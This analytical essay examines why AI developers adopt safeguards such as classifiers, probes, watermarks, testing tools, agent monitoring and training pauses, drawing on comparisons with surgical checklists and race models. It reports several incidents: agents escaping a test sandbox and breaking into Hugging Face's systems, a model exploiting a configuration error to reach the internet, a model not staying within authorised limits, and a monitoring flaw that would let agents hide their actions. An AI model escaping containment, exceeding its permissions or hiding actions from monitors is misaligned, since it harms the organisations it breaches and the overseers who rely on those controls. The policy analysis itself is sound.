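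Anthropic seems to have decided which models got its stricter safeguards by assessing each model. It extended them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, four months before it published the cheaper classifier design. In October it released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under its less strict standard, because tests suggested that the model was less dangerous. The saving could still have led Anthropic to use classifiers more widely, as it may have been using cheaper versions before it described them in public. For a product that costs $1 billion a year to run, the published design would cut the classifiers' bill from $237 million to about $10 million.

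Low computing costs probably also made it easier for Anthropic to cover much more of biology and computer security with the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, but the company said it did this because of the danger of misuse.

Google's decision to put probes into Gemini seems to have depended more on running costs. Its researchers considered training the model to refuse harmful requests, but judged current training methods not robust enough to rely on alone. They also considered having a second language model check every conversation, which could double the cost of the service if the second model were as capable as the first. Probes avoided that expense, and the researchers say their findings directly informed the system Google deployed against cyberattacks.

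Google also had its own commitment, the Frontier Safety Framework. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed one of the framework's early-warning levels for computer attacks, and that the company was speeding up work on safeguards in response. The framework can explain why Google wanted a safeguard, and cost can explain why it chose probes and could run them on a service with an enormous number of users. Without probes, Google might have used a small language model or checked only a sample of conversations, so it is hard to say whether the lower cost led Google to adopt a safeguard or only let it apply one more widely.

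### Watermarks for text

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise the output of a particular AI model. Adding one takes very little computing, but only one of the two companies that developed the best-known versions adopted it.

The watermarking method uses the randomness in how a language model writes. At each step the model assigns probabilities to many possible next words and draws one at random. Google's version, SynthID, draws several candidates and runs a knockout tournament among them, with three rounds for eight candidates. In each round a secret key gives every remaining word a score of 0 or 1, the higher score in each pair wins, and ties are settled at random. Anyone with the key can later recalculate the scores for a passage. The scores average about 0.5 in ordinary text and somewhat more in watermarked text, and the difference is easier to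 detect in longer passages. Short factual answers are hard to watermark because the model has few acceptable words to choose from.

Google tested its text watermark, SynthID, on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, as Dathathri and colleagues reported in *Nature* in October 2024. Some users received watermarked responses and others ordinary ones. The shares of responses marked as good or bad differed between the two groups by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Google had already begun watermarking text in the Gemini app, and it released the software for other developers to use for free.

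In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI also had a watermarking tool, which had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents, it was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough of the text. The company's earlier detector, which didn't rely on a watermark, had caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew that detector in July 2023, six months after releasing it.

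Customers were a large part of the reason OpenAI held back its new watermarking tool. In an April 2023 OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not. A separate survey for OpenAI found that people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one. Many of the people who would benefit from a watermark, such as teachers, were not the ones using ChatGPT to write essays.

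If 30% of customers cut their use by a fifth, total use would fall by 6%. Improving the software would not recover that loss, because these customers objected to being detected. Survey answers predict behaviour poorly, but OpenAI had to decide before it could observe what customers did.

OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It said the watermark could still be detected after light paraphrasing, but that a user could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that detection would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Both concerns are legitimate, but Google deployed a watermark with much the same technical weakness.

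Google probably risked less than OpenAI by watermarking its text. Gemini had fewer users to lose to ChatGPT, and Google could also use a way to recognise AI text because its search engine ranks pages that may contain it. Few outsiders could check for the watermark at first, so students had little reason to fear that a teacher would do so. Google announced a detection website only in May 2025 and opened it to a limited group of testers. The trial on 20 million responses showed that the watermark did not noticeably worsen the writing, but it did not test how users would react if they expected to be caught using AI.

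The EU's AI Act now requires both companies, like other providers, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, with an exception for tools that only help with routine editing. The requirement took effect in August 2026, though systems already on sale got a few months longer. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

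Users in OpenAI's survey objected to a watermark that a rival product lacked. A rule that binds every provider removes that objection. OpenAI attaches signed records of origin to the images its systems make, but by the end of 2025 it had not announced a watermark for ChatGPT's text.

The Act requires marking to be effective and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of the cost. Google's free software may therefore affect companies that have not adopted it, because regulators can cite it as proof that marking text is feasible and cheap.

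### Shared tools for testing models

Free software for testing AI models has met less resistance, since it requires nothing from the models' customers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, released a tool called Inspect in May 2024. Testing a model requires software that sends it tasks, gives it tools, records what it does and marks the results. Inspect does all this, and a test written for it can be run on models from different companies. If a reliable system took two engineers six months to build, ten organisations that each built their own would spend ten engineer-years on much the same work.

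Several organisations have replaced their own software with Inspect, a shared tool for testing AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, announced in November 2024 that it was adopting Inspect. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had built and published a comparable system called Vivaria, but switched to Inspect for the measurements it released in January 2026. METR's switch is good evidence that the shared tool saves work, because METR had already built an alternative.

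Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates running and scoring tests of how AI models behave. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an AI assistant discovering fraud at the company it works for. One AI model then plays the users and the surrounding systems in a long conversation with the model under test, and another scores the transcript for deception and other faults. Anthropic says trying out an idea this way takes minutes of a researcher's time. In the first trial, its researchers tested 14 models in 111 such situations. Petri is built on Inspect, so Anthropic did not have to write the basic testing software.

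The UK institute used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, which developed Petri, also used it on the model before release, but that is weak evidence of whether lower cost leads other organisations to adopt safety measures.

These cases support premise 3, but the conditions were favourable. As with Let's Encrypt, an outside body paid for the tool and gave it away. Most of the documented users are also testing specialists, who would have had to do the work anyway and who keep all the savings. Developers that do little testing have less to gain, and testing only protects people if the developer acts on the results.

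### Monitoring AI agents after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI adopted a much more expensive measure in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents whose hacking skills it was testing escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over the following weeks, OpenAI expanded monitoring of its own research, using automated checks that pass suspicious activity to more powerful AI models for investigation and, if necessary, to staff who can stop the work.

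OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it covers, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), although the figure varies a great deal between tasks. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI later extended it to all tool use by a more advanced model, Astra.

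The 20% overhead applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. If the company monitored a quarter of its computing, the overhead would be 5% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose the actual share. A spokesperson said that the cost related to internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers. OpenAI has said it does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so its investors are paying for the monitoring for now.

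An overhead of 20% is twice the rough ceiling that Szekeres and colleagues give for ordinary software. But it mainly affects OpenAI's own researchers, and developers often tolerate slowdowns that customers never experience.

The incident best explains why OpenAI expanded its monitoring when it did. OpenAI already monitored the training and internal use it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which a model used tools. It could presumably have afforded to do so in June. In July it learned that its agents could break into another company's systems from inside a test, and within weeks it was paying for much wider monitoring. Railways similarly installed positive train control after the Chatsworth crash, although Congress had to force them to.

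OpenAI adopted safeguards for Astra partly because of an earlier commitment. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, even if the company has no plan to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from early tests that Astra might have reached that level for computer attacks. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and moved work on the model into more secure systems. OpenAI acted before it was sure, much as Anthropic had with Opus 4.

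The law probably played a smaller part. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explained how the company's practices fitted California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and described some internal practices as going beyond what the law required. The California act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fines are small compared with the cost of monitoring, but a company that ignores its framework now breaks the law as well as its own commitment. It may still change the framework if it publishes the changes and its reasons.

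Research on cheaper monitoring may have let OpenAI monitor much more than it otherwise would have. The first stage of its monitoring cascade saves money by reading the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's and Google's probes do.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended the monitoring. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no monetary figure.

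Figures on processor use give some idea of the burden imposed by the restrictions of 7 August. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing power, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

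The restriction therefore left few processors idle. It delayed work on OpenAI's most advanced model, and the processor figures do not measure that delay, but the company got other research done in the meantime. A developer with many projects can accept a pause on one more easily than a small company with a single model can. For the same reason, pausing one model may do little to slow such a developer overall.

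OpenAI began a broader pause in September after a second incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company halted training of its most capable models, blocked their internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of the restricted environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

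In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Such a delay can cost far more than monitoring, since customers may move to a competitor. Cheaper monitoring would not have changed the model's behaviour, which was the reason for the delay.

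OpenAI paid for internal monitoring, but METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the system in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified this.

By November, within four months of adopting monitoring as an emergency measure, OpenAI was presenting it as a normal part of its work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers the process from training to public release, lists monitoring alongside alignment, restricted environments and safeguards that block harmful activity.

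### Paying when rivals do not

In its original scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause development of more dangerous models if it could not make them adequately safe. This was a much larger commitment than using any classifier. The potential losses had no upper limit, because a pause might last for years while competitors took the company's customers and staff.

Anthropic dropped the promise in a revised policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped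 and careless ones did not. It committed instead to publishing its safety plans and regular risk reports.

That argument may be right, but it also suits the company making it. Either way, the change weakens the explanation that companies adopt safeguards because of prior commitments. A company's promise to itself makes it harder to go without a safeguard only while the company is willing to keep the promise. Anthropic kept its commitment on classifiers, which used some extra computing power and annoyed some users, but gave up the commitment that could have made it lose its position in the industry.

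In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic, its closest competitor, argued that it did not need to pause as long as the safeguards described in a 186-page risk report held. By the end of the month, though, Anthropic had disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' ability to carry out computer attacks.

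Both companies stopped some work without waiting for an agreement or a law. They did so after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, and they paused only selected projects, for weeks. Neither made an open-ended promise to stop. A short pause like this fits a company's own interests much better than a long one to protect the public would, because the company can recover from a two-week delay and would itself bear most of the embarrassment and legal risk of another incident.

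OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, does not think restraint by individual companies will be enough. He wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards, and he wants the companies' own frameworks to become mandatory, with outside enforcement. But Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also thinks smarter models are needed to build defences, which he sees as a strong reason to keep training them quickly. A company that believes this will see every pause as harmful to safety as well as to its profits.

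### How the decisions compare

| Measure | Main cost | Likely trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers | 23.7% more computing in the version published before release, later about 1%; false refusals | Its own scaling policy, once refusals had fallen | In use since May 2025, later on more models and subjects |
| Google's probes for Gemini | Almost no extra computing | Concern about computer attacks; low cost shaped the choice | In use in public versions of Gemini |
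| OpenAI's text watermark | Customers who might use ChatGPT less | Fear of losing users; worries about evasion and stigma | Held back |
| Google's SynthID for text | No measurable loss of quality | Google's own choice, with less to lose | In use in Gemini since 2024 and free to others |
| Inspect and Petri | Free software; users pay for computing and staff | Savings for organisations that already test models | Adopted by several testing organisations |
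| OpenAI's monitoring of agents | About 20% of the computing monitored | The Hugging Face incident, then its own framework | Expanded in 2026 and kept |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Weeks of delay; few idle processors | Two incidents and Astra's test results | Training resumed |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Potentially years of lost ground | Competition | Dropped in February 2026 |

Computing cost alone does not explain which of these safeguards developers adopted. OpenAI rejected a watermark that cost almost nothing to run and later accepted monitoring with a computing cost of 20%. Lower cost seems to have mattered most when a company already had another reason to act, because it made a safeguard practical to install and let the company apply it to more of its traffic.

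That reading rests on a handful of decisions by three large developers and a few testing organisations. Most of the figures and nearly all the stated reasons come from the companies themselves, which would rather attribute a safeguard to principle than to fear of a lawsuit. Companies also announce the safeguards they adopt but rarely mention those they reject. The public knows about OpenAI's user survey because someone gave internal documents to a newspaper, and outsiders cannot tell how many other measures developers have considered and dropped.

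## Whether adopted measures reduce total harm

Premise 4, that adoption reduces harm, can be false even after a cheaper measure has spread. Staff may report using the measure without doing so, and people who feel protected may take more risks. Developers may use the extra safety to build more powerful systems sooner, and some competitors may never adopt the measure.

### Surgical checklists in a trial and in a province

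The World Health Organization's surgical checklist costs very little to use. It has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For instance, the team checks that it has the right patient and that no needle or sponge is missing.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. But the study had no comparison group, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that improved during the same months. In the four hospitals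 in high-income countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been due to chance.

Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the surgical safety checklist. Ontario's government required its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

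The Ontario data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. They rule out the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues reported, but not a smaller benefit that would still be well worth a short conversation.

Ontario's surgical teams may have recorded the checklist as used without properly carrying it out. The province's hospitals themselves reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, and the province did not require team training. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, thought such high compliance unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed the list. Urbach and colleagues warn that much of this difference probably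 reflects which patients got a full checklist, since teams may skip items in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

By a rough calculation, poor use of the checklist could only just explain the gap between the eight-hospital study and the Ontario study. Suppose the checklist cuts deaths by 47%, the fall in the eight-hospital study, when a team completes it, and does nothing otherwise. If Ontario's teams completed it as rarely as the Dutch ones, deaths would have fallen by about 18%, which is just inside the range consistent with Ontario's data.

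The early study may also have overstated the benefit. People often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and hospitals that improve are more likely to publish their results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% but deaths did not fall.

Researchers from both studies debated the evidence in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019). Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande pointed to Scotland, where the health service made the checklist mandatory and gave hospitals careful support. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39%, but there was no such change among patients who had no operation. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme had 22% fewer deaths. David Urbach and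 Justin Dimick replied that South Carolina as a whole showed no improvement, and that hospitals willing to finish the programme differ from others in many ways. Their criticism applies less to Scotland, where hospitals could not opt out, although the Scottish safety programme included more than the checklist.

Haynes and Gawande accept that the effect of the surgical checklist may be inseparable from the training that comes with it. If so, many hospitals around the world adopted the cheap part of the measure, the checklist, without the expensive training it needed. Researchers who make an AI safeguard cheaper also risk removing the part that reduces harm.

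AI safeguards have an advantage over checklists because a classifier checks every conversation even if staff are unenthusiastic. But someone still has to set the score at which it blocks a request and respond to its alarms. A developer could run a monitor on all its agents and ignore most of the warnings, much as some domain owners signed their domain names but left out the records that made the signatures useful. This problem would show up in tests with staged attacks but not in the developer's figures for how much of its traffic the safeguard covers.

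### Drivers who feel safer

A measure that people use properly can still save fewer lives than engineers expect. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act safer. If the measure cuts the harm from each act by a fraction f, and people respond by increasing the number of such acts by a fraction g, total harm changes by a factor of

(1 − f) × (1 + g)

An increase in risky activity can cancel the benefit of a small safety improvement much more easily than that of a large one. If a measure cuts the harm from each act by 10%, its benefit disappears once people do about 11% more of the activity, whereas if it halves the harm, they would have to do twice as much.

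The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for risk compensation in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In the 1960s the American government began to require seat belts, padded dashboards and other protective equipment in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman used earlier trends to forecast how many people would have died without the rules, and found that about as many died with them. In the national figures, the rules seemed to reduce deaths inside cars but increase deaths among pedestrians, as one would expect if protected drivers drove faster. His comparison between states did not show this pattern. His argument also depends on a forecast that nobody can check.

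A trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s gave more direct evidence. Researchers compared taxis that had anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, with similar taxis without them. Over three years, the two groups had accidents at about the same rate. Observers rode along without knowing which brakes each taxi had, and they judged that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less carefully. Accidents fell the following year, after the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records.

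Seat belts don't seem to have made drivers more careless. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied belt use and road deaths across American states. If belts made drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts don't protect, should have risen where belt use rose. They found no significant evidence of this and concluded that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government estimated.

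Several differences between belts and brakes may explain these results. A driver notices better brakes at every corner but soon stops noticing a belt. Better brakes also let a driver go faster for the same risk of a crash, while a belt only makes the crash less harmful. Taxi drivers earn more by finishing each trip sooner, and they paid little for the damage until the company changed its rules. Risk compensation is likely to be larger when people notice the protection, they gain a lot by taking more risk, and others bear much of the harm.

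All of these conditions apply to AI developers, who know how well their safeguards perform, earn more by releasing more capable models and would bear only a small share of the harm from a disaster. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, allowed it to release Claude Opus 4 under its own policy. Judging their effect on total harm would require comparing Opus 4 with classifiers both to Opus 4 without them and to no release at all. The comparison with no release is less favourable to the classifiers, although a delay might have sent some customers to competitors with weaker safeguards.

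### Developers who spend the gain on performance

Competition can make risk compensation much stronger, because a developer that turns down extra performance may lose to one that accepts it. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe described this in a 2022 working paper on what they call the safety-performance tradeoff. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built a web app of the model with Trager, gives a hypothetical example in which a breakthrough lets every developer align many of its AI systems at little cost, but a few years later the systems they deploy are as risky as before.

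With invented numbers, the model works like this:

1. A developer can build a system with a performance of 100 and a 10% chance of disaster. At 110 the chance would be 14%, and at 120 it would be 20%. The developer stops at 100 because going further would add more risk than the better chance of beating its rivals is worth.
2. A breakthrough halves the risk at every level of performance, so a system at 100 now carries a 5% risk.
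3. Extra performance now adds less risk than it used to, so the developer moves up to 110, where the risk is 7%.
4. Its rivals do the same, so none of them gains a lead and each is tempted to go further. If they all reach 120, the risk is back at 10%.

The developers in this example have a more powerful product, but the public is no safer than before the breakthrough.

Developers cancel out the safety gain only if they have room to raise performance. If systems with performance above 110 are too expensive for anyone to build, the risk ends at 7% and the breakthrough has done some good. A breakthrough that cut the risk by 95% instead of half would leave it at 0.7% even at that ceiling. In the model, small improvements may therefore achieve nothing until the cost of alignment falls far enough for developers to reach the ceiling, after which every further improvement makes the public safer.

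Oddly, safety research is therefore more certain to help when developers are reckless than when they are fairly careful. A reckless developer already builds the most powerful system it can, so a safety technique can only make that system safer. A fairly careful developer has held back, and a small safety improvement may encourage it to build a more powerful system. Modeling Cooperation concludes that when developers are somewhat careful, only the largest improvements are guaranteed to help.

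A breakthrough could also raise total risk in the model, but only under two restrictive assumptions: that the improvement works at every level of performance, and that the chance of winning the competition depends on performance in one particular mathematical way. Modeling Cooperation therefore considers a net rise highly unlikely in practice.

The ceiling is less reassuring over a longer period, because new chips and better training methods let developers build more powerful systems each year. A ceiling that limits risk now may be much higher in five years. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the ceiling, as it would if a technique for making AI systems follow instructions also made them more capable. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case, though probably less than among developers far below the ceiling.

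### What developers do with spare computing power

Lowering a safeguard's overhead frees computing power, which the developer can spend on more safety or on more performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a closely related question, which is whether cheaper computing makes competing developers safer. In their model each developer divides its computing between performance, p, and safety, s:

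p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety, and A and B are constants that measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance rises, so a high θ means a high safety tax. Safety is expressed as odds, so s = 9 means a 90% chance that the developer causes no disaster.

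If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and s starts at 9. When θ is 0.5, doubling raises s to about 10.7, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90% to 91.5%. When θ is 1.5, s falls to about 7.6 and the chance falls to 88.3%.

Developers could change how they divide their computing, so Jensen and colleagues calculated the choices that no developer would want to change, given what the others were doing. When the developers were identical, cheaper computing made a disaster less likely if θ was below α/β and more likely if θ was above it. Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced AI systems, so the model can't yet predict which effect cheaper computing would have on them.

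Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidising computing for a single developer. A small subsidy to a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals often raised the risk, because the rivals took less care in order to keep up. A very large subsidy nearly eliminated the risk, because the favoured developer got far enough ahead to concentrate on safety.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that computing is the only thing developers buy, the winner takes the whole prize, and no one can leave the race. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at many sample values but did not prove them in general.

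### How much of the benefit a race takes back

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants online to play companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units.

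Unsafe choices built up a risk that a player who won or tied would lose everything earned in the game. A player who always chose unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The first result is mildly reassuring for premise 4, because players facing the lower risk did not choose unsafe development more often.

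The researchers then looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and this held in every version of the analysis. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker. It was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The researchers had not originally planned to look for either pattern, so another experiment should test both before anyone relies on them.

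If the patterns are real, a safety measure that slows its user could lead that user to take risks later, once a rival has pulled ahead. A measure that slowed its user less would reduce that danger. But the players risked only their own winnings, while an AI developer also puts other people at risk and so has less reason to be careful.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe at any company destroys the prospects of all of them. Three companies choose how much of their computing to use for making AI more capable. Each gains by arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. At the start, each uses 50% of its computing for capability and 5% for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not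 offer it as an estimate.

Gan then made safety research more productive and calculated how the companies would respond:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies keep their old speed | Risk after they speed up | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 75.0% | 75.0% | None |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| 2 times | 31.6% | 44.0% | 29% |

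In each case the companies raced faster, but the fall in risk was still 66% to 74% of what it would have been at the old speed. In the last row they had reached the limit of 95% of computing used for capability, so they could not speed up further, as with the ceiling in Trager and colleagues' model.

Gan's result is more encouraging than complete cancellation would be, but the exact shares deserve little weight. In the model, companies set their capability spending once for the whole race, cannot adjust their safety spending in response to events, and earn nothing from customers during the race. More productive safety research is also only one way for safety to get cheaper. A cheaper filter against misuse, for example, might change the race very little.

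Both models allow for rules that keep developers from offsetting the safety benefit by taking more risk. For instance, a limit on the risk of each release would let a developer use a better safeguard to build a stronger system, but only if the risk stayed within the limit. Without such a rule, the benefit depends on how much developers gain from being slightly ahead of their competitors.

### When some developers hold out

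Developers have different adoption thresholds, so even a large fall in cost may leave some of them without the measure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others, and that a measure removes this risk completely. Without the measure, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%

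If three developers adopt it, only two can still cause a disaster, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.98^2 = 4.0%

Partial adoption therefore removes more than half of the annual risk. But either of the two remaining developers can still cause the whole disaster alone, and the risk recurs every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 33% with three adopters, compared with 64% with none.

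The benefit is smaller if the developers that don't adopt the measure are also the most dangerous. Suppose the three adopters had started with a risk of 1% each and the other two with 3.5% each. The total risk would again be 9.6% before adoption, but would fall only to 6.9%. This is plausible because a developer that cares little about accidents is likely to be both careless in other ways and reluctant to pay for safeguards.

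Partial adoption protects least against people who can choose which AI system to use. Someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one capable model that doesn't filter such requests. If three of five developers add a filter, that person can use a model from one of the other two, so the risk may hardly fall until all five have added it. The filters still help if the unprotected models are less capable, or if some people give up after the first refusal.

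Other harms add up across developers, so each adopter reduces the total whatever the rest do. If faulty advice from each of five equally popular AI systems injures 100 people a year, and a measure prevents all such injuries from any system that uses it, adoption by three of the five developers cuts the total from 500 to 200. A developer that doesn't adopt the measure can undo this reduction only by taking customers from those that did.

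Customers may well switch to a competitor if a safeguard makes a product slower or more likely to refuse. In the example of five equal developers, suppose the two that haven't adopted the measure gain so much business that the risk from each rises from 2% to 5%. The chance of a disaster would then be 9.8%, slightly more than if nobody had adopted it. Users have little reason to switch if they barely notice a safeguard, so reducing delays and refusals can preserve the reduction in risk as well as encourage adoption.

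The same reasoning applies if only the developer that wins the race can cause a disaster, which Jensen and colleagues also modelled. If five equally matched developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster if they win, the overall risk is 2%. It falls to 0.8% when three of them adopt a measure that does not slow them down. If the measure slows them so much that the other two have a combined 80% chance of winning, the risk falls only to 1.6%.
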